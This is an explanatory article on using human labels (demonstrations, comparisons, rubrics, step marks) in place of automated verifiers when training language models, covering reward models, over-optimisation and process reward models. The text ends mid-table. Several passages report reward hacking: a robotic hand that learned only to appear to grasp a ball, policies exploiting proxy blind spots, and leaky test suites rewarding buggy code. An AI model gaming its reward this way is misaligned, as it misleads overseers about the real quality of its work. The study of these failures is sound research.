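# Human labels in place of general verification in AI training

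## What a verifier does in training, and how human labels stand in for one

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system produces an output, something scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use reinforcement learning after a much longer stage in which the model learns to predict text from books and the web.

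For some tasks, a short program can score a model's output, for example by checking a sum against the known answer or by running code and checking the result. No such program exists for a legal memo, a proof in ordinary prose or a summary of a patient's notes. For these tasks, developers have mostly paid people to provide worked answers, comparisons, marks, checklists and tests, and have then trained models to reproduce what those people recorded.

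Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. A *verifier* is any program, person or other model that scores whether an output is correct or good. Researchers can use its score, the verification signal, to train the policy or to pick the best of several finished outputs.

### The training loop

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes one iteration of the training loop in four steps, using a common algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). First, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt. Second, a rule or a learned model scores each answer. Third, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which gives each answer an "advantage". Fourth, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the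 others less likely.

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a maths question and gets one right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. But if all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the update does nothing. The loop can only amplify right answers that the policy already sometimes produces, a limit that Rad and colleagues derive formally.

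A demonstration is a worked answer that a person has written for the model to learn from. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive word of that answer. Nobody scores anything, and the model makes no attempts of its own. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, says that imitation gets a model to the point where it sometimes succeeds, and that it should then learn from its own attempts because its strengths differ from those of the people it copied. He calls it well accepted that, for maths word problems, reinforcement learning works better than fine-tuning on human-written reasoning, though he cites no experiment. *RASPER* (2026), which describes a system for summarising clinical notes, also puts fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, on the ground that reinforcement learning can be unstable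 when it starts from an unadapted model.

### What makes a task easy to verify

Checking a solution often takes less work than producing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of a sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but a layperson minutes to try out. This advantage can disappear or reverse. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence that would take years to test.

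Wei's "verifier's law" says that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks quality closely, and the score can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them. Patient summaries do badly on most of these. Doctors disagree about what belongs in a summary, a careful check requires reading the chart, and running more checks at once requires more doctors.

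Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and AI systems have solved most of them. This is weaker support than it looks because, as he notes, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks to compare against. His proposed mechanism is more persuasive. Fast, accurate scores let a developer make many updates that each carry a lot of information.

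Andrej Karpathy, formerly a researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, has made a similar claim about jobs. In a passage that Willison (2025) reposted on his weblog, Karpathy says verifiability is the feature that best predicts what neural networks can learn to do well, and asks whether an AI can "practice" the task. To practice, it needs an environment where it can start again, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* cites his view that progress on unverifiable tasks has to come from generalisation, with "fingers crossed", or from "weaker means like imitation". Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, presents the idea as a guide to which tasks will be automated next, which leaves open whether the unverifiable ones will follow later.

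The purest use of the idea is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from a check such as a known answer or a test suite. Karpathy, in a review of the year excerpted by Willison (2025), called it the new major training stage of 2025. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as replacing costly human labelling with automated verifiers. The scoring is automated, but somebody usually had to prepare the check. To make a task more verifiable, Wei advises doing this work up front, by preparing an answer key for a maths problem or good test cases for a programming one. When a person prepares them, answer keys and test suites are human labels too. They differ from a doctor's opinion in that a machine can apply them many times without consulting a person again.

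### Five labels for one summary

In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman with heart failure leaves hospital after four days. Her doctors have doubled her diuretic, found her potassium low and asked for a blood test within a week, and her notes record a penicillin allergy. The policy has to condense thirty pages of notes into half a page for her family doctor.

A hospital doctor could write that half-page summary herself, as a demonstration for the model. A demonstration shows the model everything at once, including what to leave out. But it is slow to write, and it records only one acceptable summary when there may be hundreds.

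She could instead read two machine-written summaries and pick the better one. Suppose summary A reads smoothly but omits the blood test, B is clumsy but includes it, and she picks B. Her comparison takes a couple of minutes and requires no writing, but it records only her preference. This one pair doesn't show whether she cared about the blood test or preferred B's style, and it takes many pairs to distinguish the two.

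When a clinician marks a summary sentence by sentence, the marks keep more of her reasoning than a single mark on the whole would. She might note that the diuretic is right, the potassium value is wrong, and the follow-up is missing, so the training signal shows where the faults are. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) automates a similar process. A language model splits a clinical text into separate claims, a further step checks them against the recorded conversation, and the result serves directly as the reward, with no human-written target.

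With a rubric, the doctor decides how to score the summaries before she sees any. She might give 5 points for the blood test and its deadline, 5 for the new dose and 3 for the allergy, and take off 8 for an invented diagnosis. A summary with the test and the dose but no allergy then earns 10 of 13. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a general form of this method. Each prompt comes with plain-language criteria, each with a whole-number value. A judge model answers yes or no on every criterion, and a reward function turns the answers into one number. Rubrics can also be generic. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains a model in simulated consultations, has a language model grade clinical documentation on nine fixed qualities, including whether it is accurate, thorough and succinct. That judge receives the true facts of the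 simulated case, which help it considerably but would not be available on a real ward.

Finally, she and a programmer could write code to reject any summary that runs over 300 words, has no follow-up heading or omits a drug on the discharge prescription. This test runs in milliseconds and gives the same result every time. But it doesn't check most of what matters, so a summary could pass by naming every drug even if every dose was wrong. *ASCRIBE* (2026), on Thai clinical notes, uses a similar check for the standard "SOAP" layout (subjective, objective, assessment, plan) and adds four other rewards for qualities such as completeness and factual support.

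### Distilling people, and distilling models

The doctor cannot grade every summary during training. With 10,000 sets of notes and eight attempts at each, the policy writes 80,000 summaries in a single pass, which would take about 6,700 hours to read at five minutes each. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) starts from the premise that experts can still give good supervision in hard-to-verify fields, but only on a small number of outputs, so training has to use a proxy for them.

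"Distillation from humans" here means training a model to reproduce human knowledge or judgement from recorded examples. The policy trains directly on demonstrations. Developers usually use comparisons and marks to train a *reward model*, which learns to predict the score a person would give to any output. A rubric needs a judge model to apply it. A programmed test runs by itself, so it needs no learned model to stand in for a person.

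"Distillation" on its own usually means copying another model. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* discusses it under synthetic data, meaning data generated at least partly by another AI model. *RASPER*, for example, had no human-written summaries of individual hospital visits, so its developers had GPT-5.4 mini write the target summaries and trained a smaller model on those. Doctors' judgement entered at that stage only through what GPT-5.4 mini had already absorbed. Rubrics fall between human labels and distillation, since a doctor writes the criteria and a model decides whether a summary meets them.

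The distinction matters most to the developers of the strongest models. Copying a teacher requires a better teacher, and Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that this becomes infeasible for a model at the frontier. They add that human annotation is expensive and may offer little signal where models already outperform people. Laboratories still buy a lot of it, and some observers take this as a sign that the laboratories' models generalise poorly.

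### The generation–verification gap

Distilling human judgement into a model may take it further than distilling human answers, because a doctor who could not write an excellent summary may still recognise one. The *generation–verification gap* is the difference between how well a model can produce good answers and how well it, or a separate verifier, can recognise them. If the gap is positive, a policy can learn from judgements to write better than its judges.

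Song and colleagues measure the gap by what the verifier's scores are worth. Let J(f) be the average true quality of the outputs of a generator f. Reweight those outputs by the scores of a verifier g, for instance by discarding everything below a threshold, and measure the average again:

gap(f, g) = J(f, reweighted by g) − J(f)

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a similar definition, in which the gap is positive when the answer a verifier picks from several candidates is right more often than a single generated answer.

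A positive gap is common but not guaranteed. Song and colleagues found that, on maths problems, small models such as Llama-2 7B gained nothing from filtering their own answers under nearly every verification method, even though they solved some of the problems. When the researchers had one model generate answers and another verify them, the gap grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator.

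The gap between verifying an answer and producing one has different causes in different tasks. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates a factual gap (picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it), a computational gap (checking a solution takes fewer steps than finding it) and an aesthetic gap (readers recognise great prose they could not write). Only the first two have an objective measure of success, and a patient summary also involves aesthetic judgement. To study the factual gap, the researchers fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. A judge model that did the same could approve a summary that follows outdated dosing guidance.

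### The same verifier on a harder task

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 200 of 1,000 answers are right, it accepts 180 of those and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so about 69% of the answers it accepts are right. If the questions get harder and only 20 of 1,000 answers are right, it accepts 18 of those and 98 of the 980 wrong ones, and the share drops to about 16%.

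| Right answers before checking | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 in 1,000 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 20 in 1,000 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The verifier is as accurate as before. It multiplies the odds of a right answer by nine (90% divided by 10%), from 1:4 to 9:4 on the easier questions and from 1:49 to 9:49 on the harder ones, where the odds start so low that they remain low. To get back to 69% on the harder questions, it would have to accept less than 1% of wrong answers.

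Holding the acceptance of right answers at 90% is probably generous, too. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had fifteen language models judge one another's answers to more than 4,000 questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Verifiers recognised right answers less often on harder questions. If acceptance of right answers fell from 90% to 60% in the example, the 16% would become 11%.

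This arithmetic matters most when somebody acts on the accepted answers or fine-tunes a model on them. Verifier errors do less harm in reinforcement learning. Rad and colleagues model training with a noisy verifier and find that the direction of learning depends only on J, the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones (a different J from the quality measure above). Here J is 0.8. In their model, wrong answers eventually disappear if J is above zero, with noise mostly changing the speed, and take over if J is below zero. They reproduced this switch at zero with a small model writing Python under artificial noise.

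The speed of learning can still be decisive. In their equation, the share of wrong answers, p, falls at a rate proportional to J·p²(1 − p)²/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. With the numbers above, learning starts roughly 49 times slower on the harder questions than on the easier ones. With a perfect verifier it would still start about 23 times slower, so most of the slowdown comes from the rarity of right answers, and the verifier's mistakes roughly double it.

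### Four tests of general verification

The verifier in that example had known, fixed error rates. To replace people on every task, a verifier would have to stay accurate when conditions change, and four changes matter in particular. Suppose a hospital has trained a reward model on cardiologists' comparisons of discharge summaries.

The model faces *new tasks* when the hospital uses it on referral letters from the same clinic, and *new fields* when the summaries come from a psychiatric ward or a law firm. Both cases test whether the model learned what makes a summary good or only what cardiologists tend to mention.

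Stronger generators pose a separate difficulty because their mistakes can be subtler. Zhou and colleagues found that as the generator improved, verifiers caught substantially fewer of its wrong answers and recognized only slightly more of its right ones. Their experiment used only questions with a single correct answer, so it does not cover summaries. It would be surprising if the problem were milder there, since a summary can plausibly omit something without any sign of it in the text.

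The remaining test is *pressure from training*. Training moves a policy towards whatever the verifier scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. Past some point, the score can keep rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may drift as training proceeds. Cai and colleagues offer corrections for a noisy verifier, but these depend on estimates of its error rates, and in a field without answer keys, somebody has to judge outputs to produce those estimates.

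A verifier's mistakes are harder to notice when they cluster than when they are spread evenly. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training against real test suites that accept some wrong programs. As Rad and colleagues' theory predicts, the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any of the three model families. Yet in one run, close to half of the reward that leaked through went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in tasks that an auditor could have identified in advance. A hospital using a verifier like that could see a good average score even though the verifier passed the same dangerous omission every time.

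## Preference labels: reward models trained on human comparisons

Reward models trained on human comparisons are the oldest of these substitutes for a verifier. Researchers used them from 2017 to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games, and later to train models that summarise text. In 2022, OpenAI used the method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions.

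### From a choice to a score

The training loop needs a number for each output, which a comparison doesn't supply. Developers usually get one from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It assumes that each output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring output 1 to output 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

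P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

The reward model is typically a language model whose last layer has been swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair with winner w and loser l, the loss to minimise is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice:

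loss = log(1 + exp(r_l − r_w))

The doctor preferred summary B, which was clumsy but included the blood test, to the fluent summary A. If the reward model initially scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.4, it gives her choice a probability of 35%, and the loss is 1.04. The update raises B's score and lowers A's. The gradient for each score has a size of 0.65, which is the probability the model gave to her preferring A. If later updates bring the scores to 0.5 for A and 1.3 for B, the probability of her choice rises to 69%, the loss falls to 0.37 and the size of the gradient falls to 0.31. Each update also raises the scores of other summaries that resemble B, whether because they mention a follow-up test or because they are clumsy.

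The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. A reward model can therefore rank two summaries without indicating whether either is good enough to use. OpenAI's researchers set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their own labellers averaged zero.

### What InstructGPT's labellers supplied

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The contractors wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set covering about 13,000 prompts. For a set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine model answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 full rankings would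 contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

Those comparisons carry less information than the same number of independent ones, because many come from one person ranking one set of answers. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from each prompt together fixed this. The last stage, reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts, used no new human labels because the reward model scored every answer.

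Ouyang and colleagues' training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their disagreement limits how accurately any reward model can predict one person's choice. If labellers are interchangeable, the limit is between 73% and 84%. It is 73% if about 45% of pairs were obvious to everyone and the rest were coin tosses, and 84% if each labeller had an 84% chance of picking the more popular answer in every pair. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers whose comparisons they had trained on, and 69.6% by labellers who were new to them. The models may have been close to the limit or more than ten points short of it.

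Labellers preferred the largest of the resulting InstructGPT models to a GPT-3 of equal size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt chosen to help it follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

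Another comparison is more relevant to why OpenAI needed people. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks chosen largely because a program can score them. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to both versions nearly four times in five. This was partly because classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically, made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

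Most of these results come from the same pool of people who supplied the training labels, so they partly measure how well the policy learned that pool's preferences. But labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. In informal tests, the policy could also answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of the data was in English.

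### Over-optimisation

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the policy drifted away from its fine-tuned starting model. The reward model had learned from comparisons of ordinary answers, mostly written by that starting model, so its scores might not be reliable for very different answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the drift grows. Tracking true quality would have taken an enormous number of human labels, so they instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard and treated its score as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90% of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

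They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other way was reinforcement learning. For both, they measured the distance from the starting policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

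best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gains and β sets how fast they turn into losses. The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, so at d = α/2β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
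| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

In this example, choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six, even though the proxy scores the chosen answer much higher. For reinforcement learning, the slope is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where true reward peaks at βd. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, true reward peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7.

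Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true quality mainly to answers that no longer resemble those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better among the labelled pairs, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps making answers longer after this stops improving them. Similarly, a reward model for patient summaries could keep rewarding mentions of more drugs after they stop being useful. Random errors in the proxy would not by themselves cause the decline. The highest-scoring answer would owe part of its score to luck, so true quality would rise more slowly than the score, but under fairly mild assumptions it would keep rising.

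The decline was smaller with larger proxies and with more comparisons. Below roughly 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, whereas using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, so the limiting factor was the number of labels. In this setup, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one in InstructGPT, had only the same effect as stopping earlier, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

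Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the policy directly on preference pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments used as a proxy for true quality.

Experiments with a gold model also cannot show the gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention an early experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A proxy that perfectly predicted people's choices would have rewarded this behavior. Gao and colleagues' curves therefore probably understate the problem for human labels.

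### How far more comparisons help

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) estimate how much a developer gains by buying more labels. They repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward it could reach before over-optimisation.

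This peak grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of log M. On the fitted curve, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak by the same amount as going from 300,000 to a total of about 1.2 billion. The exact form is uncertain, because plain log M fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy, and on that curve the total would be 150 million. Growth in direct proportion to M fitted badly in every setting.

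The researchers derive the same limit mathematically. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most the smaller of σ√(2K) and σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given labelled answer is relevant to a new prompt. Raising K above log(1 + 2pM) gains nothing and risks over-optimisation, so the number of comparisons effectively determines how long to train.

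The work by Aouad and colleagues has two limits as evidence about human labelling. First, they used no human participants and trained no policy, but selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model. Second, their theorem covers comparisons chosen in advance, before anyone knows which answers are good. A developer who keeps collecting comparisons as the policy improves may do better.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

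Benchmarks for reward models test whether a model scores the answer known to be best above the others. RewardBench was the first popular one, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF.

Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), comes from a group led by the Allen Institute for AI and contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of the six categories, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth, "ties", uses questions with several correct answers and tests whether the model scores all of them above every wrong one. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original benchmark. The table compares the leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with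 a general chatbot prompted to act as judge and a reward model the researchers trained.

| Model | Facts | Exact instructions | Maths | Safety | Relevance | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Researchers' own (70 billion parameters) | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 |

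These are 2025 models, and current ones may well do better. All three are weakest on exact instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", which a one-line program can check perfectly, so developers have little reason to use a learned score for them.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) leads because it used a much larger set of labels. The researchers gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. Human annotators did a small part of this work, checking pairs over eight rounds under a strict protocol that allowed search engines and AI assistants. The researchers looked for pairs that the current reward model got wrong, found similar unlabelled pairs, and had language models label those using the human decisions as examples in the prompt. That stage yielded about a million pairs. Language models and reward models filtered the rest with no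 further human input.

Scores on RewardBench 2 rose sharply, from 71.8 for an earlier Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B to 84.1 for its successor on the same base. The smallest new model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9 across seven benchmarks, about level with an older Skywork model of 27 billion. Scores improved less on a benchmark of real people's preferences, where a new 8-billion-parameter model reached 70.6%, against 62.2% for the older 8-billion model. That is still below the 73% rate at which InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another, though they judged different material.

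*WorldPM* (2025) tested the effects of scale by training models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preferences from public forums. The models got steadily better at spotting deceptive answers as data and model size increased. On questions with definite answers, only the larger models improved. There was no upward trend on subjective preferences, which were collected from a limited number of people or AI judges. This may be because small groups have tastes that forum votes do not reveal. More forum data might teach a reward model to notice a padded patient summary, but would probably not teach it what one hospital's cardiologists want to read. Training on the forum data did give models a better starting point for learning from smaller sets of human preferences, including one with 7,000 examples.

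### Outside the labelled material

The InstructGPT reward models lost only about three points when the labelers changed and the tasks stayed the same. Reward models seem to have more trouble when the tasks change. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 brought no consistent improvement on newer benchmarks. Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their developers may partly have been fitting that one benchmark.

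Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two different label collections. One helped most with safety and relevance, the other with facts. In maths, the choice of labels mattered far less than the choice of base model. Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that was already good at maths beat ones built on Llama models ten times larger. The preference labels apparently taught these models little maths and mostly drew on what the base model already knew. If so, a reward model will extend to a new field when its base model understands that field and the people there want similar things. A hospital cannot infer either condition from a good score on discharge summaries.

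Malik and colleagues then tested how well the benchmark scores predicted the reward models' performance in use. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers, their scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. The scores were much less predictive in reinforcement learning. Among 17 reward models, the reasonably good ones all produced policies of similar quality. But results dropped sharply if a reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or had been trained on a different set of prompts than those used in reinforcement learning. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. A reward model is therefore less reusable than its benchmark score suggests, and the researchers advise developers to train their own using the recipe of a good one.

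### Updating the reward model during training

If a reward model fails because the policy has moved away from the labelled answers, one remedy is to label the new answers. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of doing this over k rounds of training, with a fresh reward model each time. Under the favourable assumptions that α and β stay the same throughout and that distances add up, their formula gives a peak k times further out and k times as high. They warn that this can hold only up to some number of rounds.

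Ye and Benton tested such a loop in May 2026, using a strong language model in place of a human expert. In one experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued stories and scored them out of 100. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for AI safety experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both experiments, the proxy was a copy of the policy's own model, prompted or fine-tuned to grade like the expert.

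In the first version of the loop, the policy trains against the proxy for 50 steps, and the expert then marks about 100 outputs. Training continues unless the marks have fallen significantly. If they have, training stops, the expert critiques fresh outputs, and the researchers add what they learn to the proxy's prompt, as a rubric or as graded examples. The second version fine-tunes the proxy on the expert's critiques. These proxies were harder to over-optimise, so the researchers updated them at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps rather than waiting for the marks to fall.

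For comparison, they first trained each policy directly on the expert's marks, using on the order of 100,000 marks. This raised the marks by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows what share of that improvement each of the other methods recovered, and how many times fewer expert judgements it needed.

| Method | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy never updated | 8% | 39% |
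| Expert feedback added to the proxy's prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on fewer critiques | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Prompting was a weak way to update the proxy. With rubrics, almost all the gain came from the early rewrites. For the experiment plans, prompting did no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. Once the policy had adapted to a proxy's blind spots, changing the prompt rarely restored the proxy's agreement with the expert. Prompting fell far short of gains that grow in proportion to the number of rounds, though fine-tuning came closer.

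Training on the expert's written critiques alone worked as well as training on both critiques and marks, given equal amounts of data. A proxy trained only on the marks, with as much data as the most heavily fine-tuned version, began to over-optimise within 200 steps after every update. An expert's time may therefore be better spent explaining judgements than making more of them.

It is uncertain how far these savings would carry over to people. Claude's marks varied by 4 or 5 points when it regraded the same story, but it was one judge with one set of instructions. InstructGPT's labellers, by contrast, disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. The experts were also much stronger than the policies they judged, and the researchers ran each method only once or twice. Even the lightest fine-tuned version for stories began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update. At 20 minutes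 per critique, a human expert would need 1,000 hours to start and another 500 for each update.

Some labels serve only to detect problems. In the prompting experiments, Ye and Benton used most of their expert judgements to check for over-optimisation and choose between candidate proxies. The proxy's own score could not replace these judgements because it keeps rising during over-optimisation, and even a positive correlation between proxy and expert scores did not guarantee that training would improve the expert's scores. A hospital with a static reward model would still have to pay doctors to read outputs during training so that it knew when to stop.

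But labelling for a given task may not have to continue indefinitely. In a further experiment with the story-writing model, Ye and Benton took the proxies from successive rounds and used each to train a new policy from scratch. The first-round proxy, which had seen only the untrained policy's stories, fell short of the full improvement, while the second- and third-round proxies achieved all of it. The proxies all agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories, but the later ones stayed accurate as the stories changed. So a proxy that has learned from an expert's critiques of better stories can train another policy to that level without further updates. Training a policy beyond that level, or on another kind of writing, would probably require new critiques, because they tested each proxy only on the task and range of quality that its expert had already judged.

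## Mathematicians' marks: from labelled steps to graded proofs

If developers can turn human judgement into a reliable verifier, maths should be one of the easiest places to do it. When two people disagree about a proof, one of them has usually missed something, which need not be true when they prefer different stories. Marks from mathematicians should therefore be less noisy than preferences. Many maths problems also have a known final answer, so researchers can compare a learned verifier with a programmed check.

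### Labelling each step

An *outcome reward model* predicts whether the final answer of a written solution is right. It learns from labels that a program can produce in any quantity by checking answers against a key. A *process reward model* predicts whether each step is right. Step labels give more precise feedback, but in early 2023 developers had no simple way to get them without people. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of model on MATH, a collection of competition problems with known answers.

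OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 to write solutions with one step per line. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They used neutral for ambiguous cases, such as a step that was technically valid but unhelpful. In one problem, the model had to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. Calling the numerator x gives 5x = 2(3x − 7), then 5x = 6x − 14, and so x = 14. If the model had expanded the bracket to 6x − 7, a labeller would have marked that line negative, and the researchers would have used no labels after it.

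Labelling steps only up to the first mistake kept the comparison simple. Step labels add nothing to the overall verdict on a correct solution, and on a wrong one they add only the location of the first mistake. Marking that location takes a person little extra work, because without an answer key they have to find a mistake to establish that the solution is wrong.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 labels per solution. To avoid labelling obvious errors, the researchers looked for solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model, since that model had to be mistaken about at least one step. In a simulation with smaller models, choosing solutions in roughly this way was as useful as 2.6 times as many labels on randomly chosen ones.

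To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities:

solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K

where p_i is the predicted chance that step i is right and K is the number of steps. Six steps at 98% give a score of 0.89. If one of the six drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.09, so a single bad step is enough to sink a solution. The product also penalises length, since sixty steps at 98% score only 0.30 even though none of them looks doubtful.

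### Step labels against answer keys and voting

The researchers had the GPT-4 model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. Each reward model then picked one solution per problem, and a program checked its final answer. The process reward model's picks were right 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no verifier. The process reward model's lead over both grew as the number of candidates increased.

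This comparison was not quite fair. The outcome reward model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, and its labels came from an answer key, so solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning counted as correct. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version with smaller models, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. They trained three reward models on identical solutions: one on the large model's marks for each step, one on its judgement of the whole solution, and one on the answer key. The model trained on step marks did best at every quantity of data. The model trained on whole-solution judgements did better than the one trained on the answer key, which the researchers attribute to the large model rejecting some solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

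They also tested the original reward models on recent exams, with 100 candidate solutions per question. The questions came from three Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American students take for university credit, and from the AMC school maths competitions.

| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
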